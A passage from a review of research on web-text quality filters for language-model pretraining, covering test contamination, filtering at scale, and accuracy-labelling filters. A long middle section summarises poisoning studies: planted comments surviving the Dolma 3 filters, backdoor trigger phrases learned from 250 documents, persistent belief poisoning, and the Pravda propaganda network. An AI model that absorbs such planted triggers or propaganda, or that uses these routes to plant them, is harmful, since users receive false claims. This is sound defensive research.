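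The team also tried a method that samples web pages to match the reference set as closely as possible. With OpenOrca as the reference set, the method gave a lower loss on the reference text than the classifier did, but worse accuracy on ARC-Easy.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering works mainly by removing bad text. They argue that reference documents resembling the web pool are likely to be the worse ones, because the pool is so noisy. This is plausible for adverts and broken pages, but a document can also get a low ratio just because its kind is common. The web is full of chatty posts, so a correct, chatty explanation from Reddit could get a low ratio, and the filter would then discard pages like it.

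### Filtering a second time

Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether filtered text could be better than the reference set itself. Most reference sets are too small to train a model on, so the team built a larger one by using a classifier based on OpenOrca to select the top 20 percent of the web pool. They then trained a second classifier to distinguish this new reference set from the pool and kept the top 1 percent. A model trained on that 1 percent reached 53.8 percent accuracy on a test the paper doesn't name, compared with 50.1 percent for a model trained on the new reference set.

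This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the new reference set was already filtered web text. The experiment doesn't show that filtered web pages are better than books or an encyclopedia. In theory, the second classifier should not have been able to rank the pages within the top 20 percent. Each of those pages is exactly five times as common in the selection as in the whole pool, so an ideal classifier would give them all the same score, 5/6.

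The real classifier was a logistic regression, which gives higher scores to pages farther from the boundary between its two classes, so it probably chose much the same pages as a stricter threshold on the first classifier would have. If so, the experiment showed that the top 1 percent of pages made better training text than the top 20 percent, as the earlier results suggest.

### Whether high-scoring text is better to learn from

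Nait Saada and colleagues proposed a test of quality that doesn't depend on exams. Normally, the best way to make a model predict a certain kind of text is to train it on that kind of text. Suppose, though, that a model trained on clean text predicts dirty text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty text:

loss(trained on clean, tested on dirty) ≤ loss(trained on dirty, tested on dirty)

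There would then be no reason to train on the dirty text if enough clean text were available. This could not happen if training always found the best possible model, so the clean text must be easier to learn from. The team calls the clean dataset better "data-conditioned".

The test worked on deliberately damaged text. The team made a series of datasets, shuffling the tokens in a larger share of documents each time. Models trained on a less damaged dataset usually predicted a more damaged one better than models trained on the more damaged dataset did. The main exception was the dataset with no shuffled documents, which did not prepare models to predict shuffled text.

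Classifier scores showed no such order. When the team divided the pool into bands by score, models trained on the middle bands predicted both the bottom 30 percent and the top 5 percent better than models trained on those extremes did, possibly because the middle bands were more varied. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the score mostly reflects similarity of style or subject, and learning one style doesn't automatically make a model better at another.

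OpenOrca's texts are short, and the classifier that used them as its reference set gave short pages higher scores. This bias disappeared only when the team also used short documents as negative examples. GPT-3's filter, by contrast, gave higher scores to long pages.

A filter that selected perfectly for accuracy could also fail this test, so failing it is not evidence that a filter ignores truth. A model trained only on pages that name Canberra as Australia's capital would be worse at predicting pages that name Sydney. A model can learn a fluent false sentence as easily as a true one, though shuffled text is hard to learn from.

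### Exam questions among web pages

Strict filters that don't bring the training text closer to the reference set may instead bring it closer to the tests. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *GAPERON* while building a family of English and French models at Inria, a French research institute.

Godey and colleagues hid 35 test items among 99,965 pages from FineWeb. The items were 15 MMLU questions, ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and ten graduate-level science questions from GPQA, each with its answer. They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5 percent. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also tended to rank the items highly, while the classifier they had built for their own models did not strongly favor them.

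The DCLM classifier's preference for exam questions with solutions is consistent with its reference set of answered questions and instructions, which have the same form. The criterion in the FineWeb-Edu prompt is suitability for teaching, and exam questions meet it.

The ranking matters because test questions leak onto the web. If a filter keeps the top 5 percent of pages and a leaked question is among them, the question becomes about 20 times as common in the training text as in the pool. Godey and colleagues found exact copies of 24 percent of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, which included text selected by the DCLM classifier, but 1 percent in the data of its predecessor. The count is rough because it includes generic questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?" and misses copies with slightly different formatting.

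Leaked questions probably explain only part of the filters' gains. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its data than on the others, but an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model had the same gap, so those questions may just be easier. Godey and colleagues also deliberately added the tests to the last phase of training. Their 8-billion-parameter model reached the average score of Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen2 only once test material made up 16 percent of the text in that phase. Scattered copies in a large web dataset would presumably have a smaller effect, although a model may memorise leaks more easily if they occur earlier in training.

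Practice with the exam format may matter more. The same deliberate training raised the score on CareQA, a medical test that was not in the added material, from 39.4 to as much as 56.3 percent. If exam practice carries over to other exams, a filter could raise test scores by selecting exam-like pages, even if none contained a leaked question.

The usual evidence for quality filters is partly circular. Developers compare filters by training models on the filtered data and giving the models exam-style tests, which favors filters that select exam-like text. Developers then treat the higher scores as evidence that the selected text is of high quality, without needing to check whether it is true.

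### A filter with accuracy among its criteria

Godey and colleagues built a quality classifier that is especially relevant to truth because accuracy was one of its criteria. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to label 500,000 English and French pages as low, medium or high quality, based on six criteria: accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. Accuracy covered factual reliability and the use of credible sources. They then trained a smaller model to predict the labels from the first 512 tokens of each page. Since each page got only one label for all six criteria, a fluent and detailed page could get a high label despite some errors.

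The models trained with this filter did well in French but scored much lower than OLMo 2 on English tests:

| Test, in percent | Gaperon, 8 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| HellaSwag | 72.5 | 81.7 |
| Average of six English tests | 68.0 | 77.7 |
| Average of four French tests | 65.3 | 55.5 |

The Gaperon models did better when a language model judged their writing. Godey and colleagues had several models continue the openings of stories, book summaries, French financial news and scientific abstracts, and used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to grade the results. It rated a later version of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model above its competitors on both French collections, and above OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 on the abstracts. But the grades covered grammar, coherence, realism, originality and style, with no separate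 check of accuracy, and model judges are biased towards fluent prose.

A smaller and better controlled experiment by the same team suggests that a filter with broader criteria does not lower test scores. The team trained four models with 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each. The top tenth of pages by their own classifier gave about the same test scores as FineWeb-Edu, and these two datasets gave the best results of the four. The team then used both datasets to train the final Gaperon models, so the writing quality and test scores of those models do not reflect the new filter alone.

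The final models also differed from OLMo 2 in many other ways. Only 54 to 65 percent of Gaperon's training tokens were English, while OLMo 2 is an English model trained on more tokens in total. Godey and colleagues list several further possible causes:

- They trained with low numerical precision and let the model attend to unrelated documents packed into the same training sequence.
- They changed the data mix often and added instruction-like text early.
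- They may have used too little instruction and mathematics text in the later phases.

They nonetheless doubt that these choices played a major role. Nobody can tell how much of the gap the filter caused without training a second set of large models that differs only in the filter.

One test in their evaluation, Natural Questions, comes closer to measuring factual recall in free text because it asks for short written answers instead of offering options. With no worked examples, the Gaperon model got 18.6 percent right, compared with 25.7 percent for OLMo 2 and 7.7 percent for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 does well on most other tests, so its low score suggests that answer format affects results on this one a good deal. These results give no sign that including accuracy in the prompt improved recall, but the comparison is too confounded to rule out an improvement.

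### Training on the unfiltered pool

Most of the experiments above gave each model the same amount of fresh text, whichever filter selected it. Discarding text is a drawback for the largest models, because a small dataset runs out and developers must repeat it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) investigates whether filters still help when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce.

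The team drew 670 million tokens at random from DCLM-Pool, which holds 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, and made five filtered versions of the sample. Three each used one simple rule, such as requiring English, and kept between 28 and 50 percent of the tokens. The fourth used all the rules from the RefinedWeb dataset and kept 13 percent. The fifth also removed duplicates and applied the DCLM classifier, leaving 2.1 percent. The team trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text up to hundreds of times, and compared the best results. Their main measure was the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, which is machine-written educational text. All three datasets are cleaner than the raw pool, so the measure did not give unfiltered text an obvious advantage.

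The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on lightly filtered text however long it trained. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions. As compute increased, the pool went from the worst dataset to the best. The DCLM version contained only about 14 million tokens, which may have been too few for a fair comparison, but the unfiltered pool also gave better results than a DCLM version with 100 million tokens.

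Mohri and colleagues found that adding junk documents did little harm to larger models. Some of these documents were random letter strings, and others were real web pages with their words shuffled. With 330 million parameters and enough training, most of the mixtures with shuffled pages gave better results than the original pool alone. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Random strings don't, but the performance gap they caused mostly shrank as models grew.

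These results don't mean that developers should stop filtering now. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. Its developers had found that repeating good text could work better than a single pass through a larger, worse collection. To estimate when unfiltered text would become better for all of DCLM-Pool, Mohri and colleagues repeated their comparison with pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten passes through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

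They projected the trend to 240 trillion tokens in two ways, and both gave a crossover near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest training runs. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, which shows how different the two projections are:

| Assumption | Model size at 10³⁰ operations | Passes through the pool |
|---|---|---|
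| 600 training tokens per parameter | about 17 trillion parameters | about 42 |
| Four passes through the pool | about 170 trillion parameters | 4 |

The limit of four passes comes from earlier research on how long repeated text stays useful. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that the useful number of passes grows with the number of training tokens per parameter. The four-pass projection has fewer than six tokens per parameter, so repetition might lose its value sooner than the projection assumes.

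The agreement between the two estimates is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Both extend the trend to a pool 24,000 times as large as any the team tested. They also compare unfiltered text only with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules, so they don't estimate when unfiltered text would overtake text chosen by a quality classifier. The experiments used one standard type of model with no later training stages, and small samples contain fewer duplicates than the whole of Common Crawl. Three tests of simple science and common sense (ARC-Easy, PIQA and SocialIQA) gave results similar to those for loss, but noisier.

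### Model capacity and false text

Mohri and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why size matters. Imagine that training text contains several tasks, such as predicting ordinary prose and predicting keyword lists. In their simplified model, each task requires its own simple linear rule, and a model of rank r has room for r independent components. The smallest possible average error is

unavoidable noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

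where the σ² terms, in descending order, measure how much error the model avoids by learning each further component.

Suppose that junk contributes a component that adds 5 to the error if the model doesn't learn it, that good text contributes one that adds 3, and that the two don't overlap. A model with room for one component minimizes its average error by learning the junk, which leaves an error of 3 on the good text. Removing the junk would help this model a great deal. A model with room for two components learns both, so filtering doesn't help it.

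The theorem assumes that the inputs of different tasks don't overlap, so the input always determines which rule applies. This is roughly true of prose and random strings, but not of true and false sentences in the same style. "The capital of Australia is" can come before Canberra on one page and Sydney on another. A larger model can learn that both continuations occur, but greater size alone doesn't enable it to determine which is correct.

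Mohri and colleagues expect false text of this kind to do harm, and they analyse it separately. They treat a trained model as if it answered a question by taking a weighted vote of similar training examples. Let P be the weighted share of those examples with the right answer, a the fraction of right examples that the filter keeps, and b the fraction of wrong ones that it keeps. After filtering, the right answer's share is

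P · a / (P · a + (1 − P) · b)

and the model's loss on the right answer falls by

−log( P + (1 − P) · b/a )

This is positive only if a is larger than b, so filtering helps only if it keeps right examples at a higher rate than wrong ones. If 90 percent of the examples name Canberra and the filter keeps both kinds equally often, the model still gives Canberra a probability of 90 percent, however strict the filter is. The discussion of news audits used illustrative keep rates of 58 percent for true text and 50 percent for false text. With those rates, the probability rises to only 91.3 percent. If the false pages are better written and the filter keeps a larger share of them than of the true pages, the probability falls.

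Mohri and colleagues think this matters little for Common Crawl, because a brief check turned up few pages that contradicted the right answers to exam questions. But the web is already mostly right on those questions, so a filter has little room to improve the model's answers.

### Knowledge and truthfulness

None of these studies included a dedicated test of truthfulness, meaning whether a model avoids false statements that its training text often repeats. The closest measures were Natural Questions and exams such as MMLU and ARC. A model could improve on these by learning more textbook facts and still repeat a popular myth about cancer.

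Loss is an even poorer guide to truth. A model gets a low loss on a web page by predicting the next words, whether or not they are true. On a page promoting a miracle cure, the model that better predicts the false argument gets the lower loss.

A more direct experiment would train two models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text, with the same mix of subjects and formats, and then test both on questions about popular misconceptions. In theory, a quality filter is most likely to favour truth on these questions. If the filtered model did no better on them, it would be hard to argue that the filter makes models more truthful by selecting more accurate pages.

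## Poisoning experiments: whether false text gets through the filters

A researcher who plants text in a dataset knows what it claims and where it is, so a poisoning experiment can follow a claim from a web page, through the filters and into a model. In most such experiments, however, researchers add the text to data that has already passed the filters, then train a model and measure what it learned. Two studies also ran planted text through filters, with opposite results.

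### Gibberish

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) looked for a way for dataset owners to find out whether someone had trained a model on their data. They chose a secret prompt and response, both strings of random tokens, and used an optimisation program to generate other text that would teach a model to link the two. The secret itself never appeared in the training data. Models with up to 1.4 billion parameters still learned it, even though the planted text made up less than 0.005 percent of the tokens.

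A developer could not have found this problem by searching the data for the secret response, but the planted text was easy to spot because it was a jumble of unrelated word fragments. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a quality classifier from Nvidia on it, which rated every sample as low quality. They had not tried to make the text look natural. They also suggest a perplexity filter, but they report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the planted text, which would be unremarkable for ordinary prose, and they give no figure for ordinary pages.

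A classifier can reject gibberish without distinguishing true claims from false ones, because gibberish contains no claims. A false claim in normal English is a harder test.

### Comments in normal English

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied text that strangers can add to websites, mainly reader comments. They replaced existing comments with their own in stored pages from a Common Crawl snapshot, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the Dolma 3 pipeline. The planted comments were question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words.

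A comment reaches the training data only if three things happen, so the team multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extractor keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The result is about 0.13 percent, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15. The last factor is itself the product of three filtering stages. For a million crawled pages, the whole chain works out as follows:

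| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extractor keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Hand-written rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The quality classifier removed about half of the pages that reached it, a smaller share than either the rules or the language filters. The planted text had little effect on what any of these steps removed. With their original comments, 7.2 percent of pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5 percent with planted comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. If it is real, a planted comment lowered a page's chance of passing by about a quarter.

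The two rates are probably close because the filters score whole pages. A 37.5-word comment makes up 5 percent of a 750-word page. The Dolma 3 classifier averages over all the words, so the other 95 percent largely determine the score. The FineWeb-Edu classifier would not process a comment below a long article.

One test page had a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page scored about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly 300 times the threshold for its topic, education and jobs. The team also repeatedly revised false comments in response to the filters' decisions, but this did not significantly raise the survival rate. This result would be expected if the wording of a comment hardly affects the page's score.

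The result may differ from that of *Winter Soldier* because the comments were in normal English, or because each was a small part of an otherwise ordinary page. Neither study tested gibberish inside an ordinary page or a whole page of fluent falsehoods, so their results cannot distinguish between these two explanations. The studies also used different classifiers.

### How large the 0.13 percent is

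Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of a finished dataset. A page that passes the quality threshold may also never be used to train a model, since the developers of Olmo 3 drew different amounts of text from each quality tier.

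The estimate of 0.13 percent is closer to an upper bound than to a forecast, because it also assumes that somebody plants a comment on every page that has comments. In a separate count, the same team found that only about 23 percent of such pages had forms that accepted comments from people without an account. Some of those sites probably also block automated posting in ways that do not show up in the stored page.

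Adverts were a much less likely route for false text. The team examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages and found no text adverts. Common Crawl stores a page as the server first sends it, before a browser has filled in the adverts, so the extracted text contains none of these adverts for the quality classifier to remove.

The researchers suggest that developers could strip comments from pages before scoring the pages, or filter the comments separately. Developers could also compare snapshots of the same page over time to find newly added text. With these measures, the filters would score a comment separately from the rest of the page, but they would not check whether it is true.

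### Claims that survive rewriting

Graf and colleagues tested what happens to planted text when developers rewrite web pages before training, as Nvidia did for Nemotron-CC. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia, using 257 to 310 pages for each of four kinds of planted text.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
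| Harmful answer tied to a trigger phrase | The trigger phrase | 6.7% |
| Random characters tied to a trigger phrase | The trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition tied to a trigger phrase | The repetition | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed almost all text that depended on an exact string of characters but kept about two thirds of the claims made in ordinary sentences. The instructions were to paraphrase in good English, not to check facts, so there is no reason to think the other third were dropped because they were doubtful.

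### The effect on models

To see whether planted claims change a model, the team trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text. They mixed in passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, making up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of all tokens. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to new sentences favouring the promoted company than to the same sentences with the names swapped. A model with no preference would do so about 50 percent of the time.

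The largest model scored 52.5 percent without planted text and 71.5 percent when planted text made up 0.1 percent of its training data. Tuning the poisoned model on conversations without planted text lowered its score to 54.0 percent, only 2.6 points above an unpoisoned model tuned the same way. When planted text made up 0.01 percent of the training data, the effect left after tuning was slightly larger, 3.3 points, which suggests that differences this small are mostly noise. The test covered only three pairs of companies, with 20 questions for each.

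Smaller models kept more of the effect after tuning. The 65-million-parameter model retained about 40 percent of its original shift, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model retained about 14 percent.

The 0.1 percent in this experiment is a share of tokens, so it is not comparable with the first experiment's 0.13 percent, which is a share of pages. If 0.13 percent of training pages each contained one planted comment, and the comment made up 5 percent of its page, planted text would make up about 0.0065 percent of the tokens. That is between this experiment's two lower rates, at which the largest base model still shifted by 11.2 and 18.7 points. But reaching that rate would take comments on nearly every available page, all promoting the same claim.

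In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that changed beliefs can last. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them planted. They tested four attacks and then tuned the models in two stages, first on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers. All the attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards except the attempt to make models comply with harmful requests.

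One of the three lasting attacks concerned beliefs. Half of its 100 comparisons were factual, and the planted answer to those was always wrong. After tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model generated the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with invented areas for both. If the team divided the planted text evenly, each comparison had about a million tokens, probably far more than the rest of the dataset contained on the relative size of the two states.

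It is unclear why the beliefs lasted in this study and mostly faded in the later one. The studies differed in their tuning data and in the number and kind of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues expected natural English to pass most filters but did not test this. The later study is the first evidence that it does.

### Hidden triggers and changed beliefs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in their training data. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack needed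 no more planted documents. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

This result concerns a hidden trigger, a phrase that sets off behaviour the model otherwise never shows. It does not show that 250 false pages can change what a model says about a subject, and they might not, because they compete with true pages. In the simplified account by Mohri and colleagues, a model's answer is in effect a vote among its training examples. With 250 false passages and 1,000 true ones, the false answer's share is 20 percent. In a dataset 20 times as large, with 20,000 true passages, it falls to 1.2 percent. Ordinary text never contains the trigger phrase, so the planted documents have no competition and their share stays at 100 percent however large the dataset grows.

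Claims on which the web has little to say should behave more like triggers, and the results of Graf and colleagues fit this. Each of their models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so one can work out the amount of planted text from the rate:

| Model size | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens, roughly | Shift in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 points |
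| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points |

The same amount of planted text shifted both models about equally, even though the larger one was trained on 11 times as much other text. As with triggers, the effect depended on the amount of planted text and hardly on its percentage of the training data. The unpoisoned models had almost no preference between the companies, so their training data probably contained little that clearly favored either one. A claim that contradicts thousands of encyclopedia articles and news reports would presumably need much more planted text to have the same effect.

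Souly and colleagues also put the 250 documents straight into the training data, an advantage that a real attacker's documents would lack. The documents consisted largely of random words. The Nvidia classifier rejected such text, and paraphrasing destroyed nearly all of it, so many of these documents might never have reached a model through a filtered dataset. The team left filtering to future work. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says that attackers' main difficulty was always getting their text included, not producing enough of it.

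The study also did not test whether triggers survive later tuning. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### The Pravda network

The most discussed case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual European model, a French government agency exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Few people read the articles, so investigators concluded that they were meant mainly for language models.

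In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put false claims from a Russian fake news network to ten chatbots. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5 percent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 percent and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this. They criticise NewsGuard for publishing neither its full list of questions nor its rules for classifying answers, for choosing obscure questions, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from both Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8 percent), nearly all from Microsoft's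 Copilot, but only four of those answers used the site to support a false claim.

Five questions from NewsGuard produced 14 of the citations, and five questions about very specific stories in Pravda articles produced the other 20. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot finds only the propaganda.

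Thirteen questions is a small sample, and repeating them does not make it more varied. The two explanations are compatible, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether or not it targets them. The researchers accept that a campaign could target voids, but think Pravda's indiscriminate copying makes this unlikely.

A newer test shows how much the choice of subject matters. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which tracks online disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of its 128 answers. This does not contradict the 5 percent figure, because GDI deliberately chose subjects with little coverage and counted contested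 claims as well as false ones.

### Live search and training data

These tests provide little evidence about quality filters. According to Alyukov and colleagues' methodological appendix, all the chatbots in the 416-answer test could search the web, and GDI also describes models that retrieve pages while answering. A page found by live search has not passed through a pretraining filter. The developer can also block the site the next day, whereas text that a model learned in training is harder to remove.

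*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, examines training data directly. It reports about 40,000 pages from Pravda's English site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is still only about one page in 50,000 of a single monthly crawl. It is unknown whether any model learned from these pages. The only large base model suitable for the test, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data ending in December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

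The laboratory therefore tested the model on older propaganda by giving it an article's opening sentence to continue. The model reproduced a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article made a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. But the laboratory found no trace of a site from another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

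So at least one false article in the style of professional news probably got into a major model's training data, through filters that Penedo and colleagues say included an educational classifier. Meta's filters may have removed the missing Doppelgänger pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising their wording. The test also measures only memorisation, and a model can recite an article but still say its claims are false when asked about them.

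In the experiments above, later training weakened both the language trigger and the preference for one company. This suggests that some kinds of planted text can be remedied without training the model again from scratch, which DFRLab describes as the only remedy once harmful text has shaped a model. Later training can also have unexpected effects. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares four models that share one base model but had further training for different language communities. When researchers asked in Russian about Russian wartime claims, the model adapted for Russian users gave the firmest rejections and the one adapted for Ukrainian users gave the weakest.

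State-controlled news has already passed the first filters in much larger amounts than Pravda's articles. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes 118 million articles from state media found in the FineWeb datasets. These articles had passed the hand-written rules but had not yet gone through an educational classifier, and articles from state media are not necessarily false. TildeOpen's developers excluded the Pravda network's sites by name, along with others under European Union sanctions, rather than relying on a quality score to remove its articles.

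### Pipelines that remain untested

The evidence that filters let planted claims through comes from only one open pipeline, Dolma 3, and from short comments on other people's pages. A filter that keeps only the top tenth of its pool would probably admit fewer pages with comments, planted or not. The large AI companies may also use undisclosed defences. The evidence that classifiers stop gibberish comes from only one classifier and one method of generating the text.

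Neither study tested the DCLM or FineWeb-Edu classifiers on complete, competently written false articles, which are what a propaganda site would supply. Nor did either compare how often a filter keeps such articles with how often it keeps corrected copies.

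## Filters that try to judge accuracy

TildeOpen's developers used a list of site names to keep the Pravda network out of their dataset, a method that works no matter how well the articles are written. Other developers have had language models rate each document for something close to correctness. The most direct method is to check each claim in a text against a trusted source. This also takes the most work, and researchers have mostly tried it on model-written text rather than web pages.

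### Lists of reliable and unreliable sources

A source list gives every page on a site the same rating, based on the publisher's record. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5 percent of the articles from reliable outlets are false and 30 percent of those from unreliable outlets. Suppose also that unreliable outlets publish a fifth of all news articles. Out of every 1,000 articles there would be:

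| | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| 800 articles from reliable outlets | 40 | 760 |
| 200 articles from unreliable outlets | 60 | 140 |

Blocking the unreliable outlets would remove 60 of the 100 false articles and 140 of the 900 true ones. Most of the removed articles would be true, but the share of false articles would still fall from 10 to 5 percent. The GPT-3 filter kept articles from reliable and unreliable outlets at nearly the same rate, so it would have left the mix almost unchanged.

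Site lists work less well outside the news because most other sites are unrated. A blocklist lets in an unrated shop that sells miracle cures, and an allowlist leaves out a home cook's site. Lists also miss false comments that users post on reliable sites, and somebody has to keep adding new sites to them.

Documents from one source also vary a lot. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) rated text from Wikipedia, books, code, scientific papers and the web for educational value. Some text from every source ranked in the top 5 percent, so they concluded that choosing whole sources would be suboptimal. Accuracy probably varies within sources too, which is a reason to rate each document separately.

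### Counting facts

The QuRating team had the language model GPT-3.5-turbo compare two texts at a time, because it judged pairs more reliably than single texts. It compared 250,000 pairs for each of four qualities: writing style, educational value, required expertise, and "facts and trivia". A smaller model then learned to give each text a score s, such that the probability of text B winning against text A is

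P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

A text that scores two points higher than another should therefore win 88 percent of the time.

For the fourth quality, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which text contains more facts and trivia, with a preference for specific and obscure facts over common knowledge. This measures how many facts a text seems to contain, so a page with wrong dates for twenty battles has as many apparent facts as a page with the right dates. GPT-3.5 may have marked down errors it noticed, but obscure facts are the hardest to check from memory. The researchers also found that the word "trivia" helped the model pick out facts about fictional worlds, so a page on the family tree of an invented royal house could score well.

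Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, drawn either at random or with a preference for high-scoring text. The average score on two knowledge tests, Natural Questions and MMLU, was 14.9 percent for random text, 15.6 for text rich in facts, 15.7 for educational text and 14.1 for text in a polished style. Text with more facts seems to have helped the model recall facts a little, while polished writing did not. These results don't measure how many of the selected facts were true.

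The rating also changed the mix of subjects, as other filters do. When the team used it to choose a tenth of the pages in the AboutMe collection, it kept 19 percent of the pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6 percent of those by manicurists.

### Labels for correctness

One label in a newer dataset comes closer to measuring truth. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes a collection of 23.6 billion web documents labelled in 12 categories, including "technical correctness". A Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters labelled about 105 million documents, and a model with half a billion parameters learned from a sample of these to label the rest.

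The team compared Qwen's labels with those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Category | Random web documents | Science and technology documents |
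|---|---|---|
| Broad subject | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Education level | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The models' labels mostly matched for a page's subject and intended readers, but agreement was much lower for technical correctness, the lowest of all 12 categories. Another candidate, the much larger DeepSeek-V3, reached about 0.6 on technical correctness, which was also its lowest result. Models have improved since then and would probably agree more often today. Even perfect agreement would not prove the labels right, because several models can make the same error.

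Essential AI used the label, together with labels for subject and reasoning, to select 433 billion tokens of medical text. The team took a model that had trained on 320 billion tokens of general web text and gave it 80 billion more, either from the same general dataset or from the medical selection. These are the scores on four medical tests, in percent:

| Text in the last phase | MMLU, medical subjects | CareQA | MedQA | PubMedQA |
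|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text chosen by the DCLM classifier | 31.0 | 26.9 | 25.9 | 70.6 |
| Medical text labelled as correct | 29.5 | 27.7 | 28.1 | 67.0 |
| The same medical text, also filtered with the DCLM classifier | 39.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 | 68.6 |

The medical text labelled as correct made little difference by itself. The largest gain, nearly ten points on MMLU, came from adding the DCLM classifier, whose score can barely change when a single fact is changed. The team had removed text that overlapped with the test questions, so leaked copies are unlikely to explain the gain. The classifier gives high scores to exam-like text, which may still have helped. The team never trained a model on the same medical text without the correctness label, so the label's effect can't be isolated.

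### A pretraining run that selected for "Accuracy"

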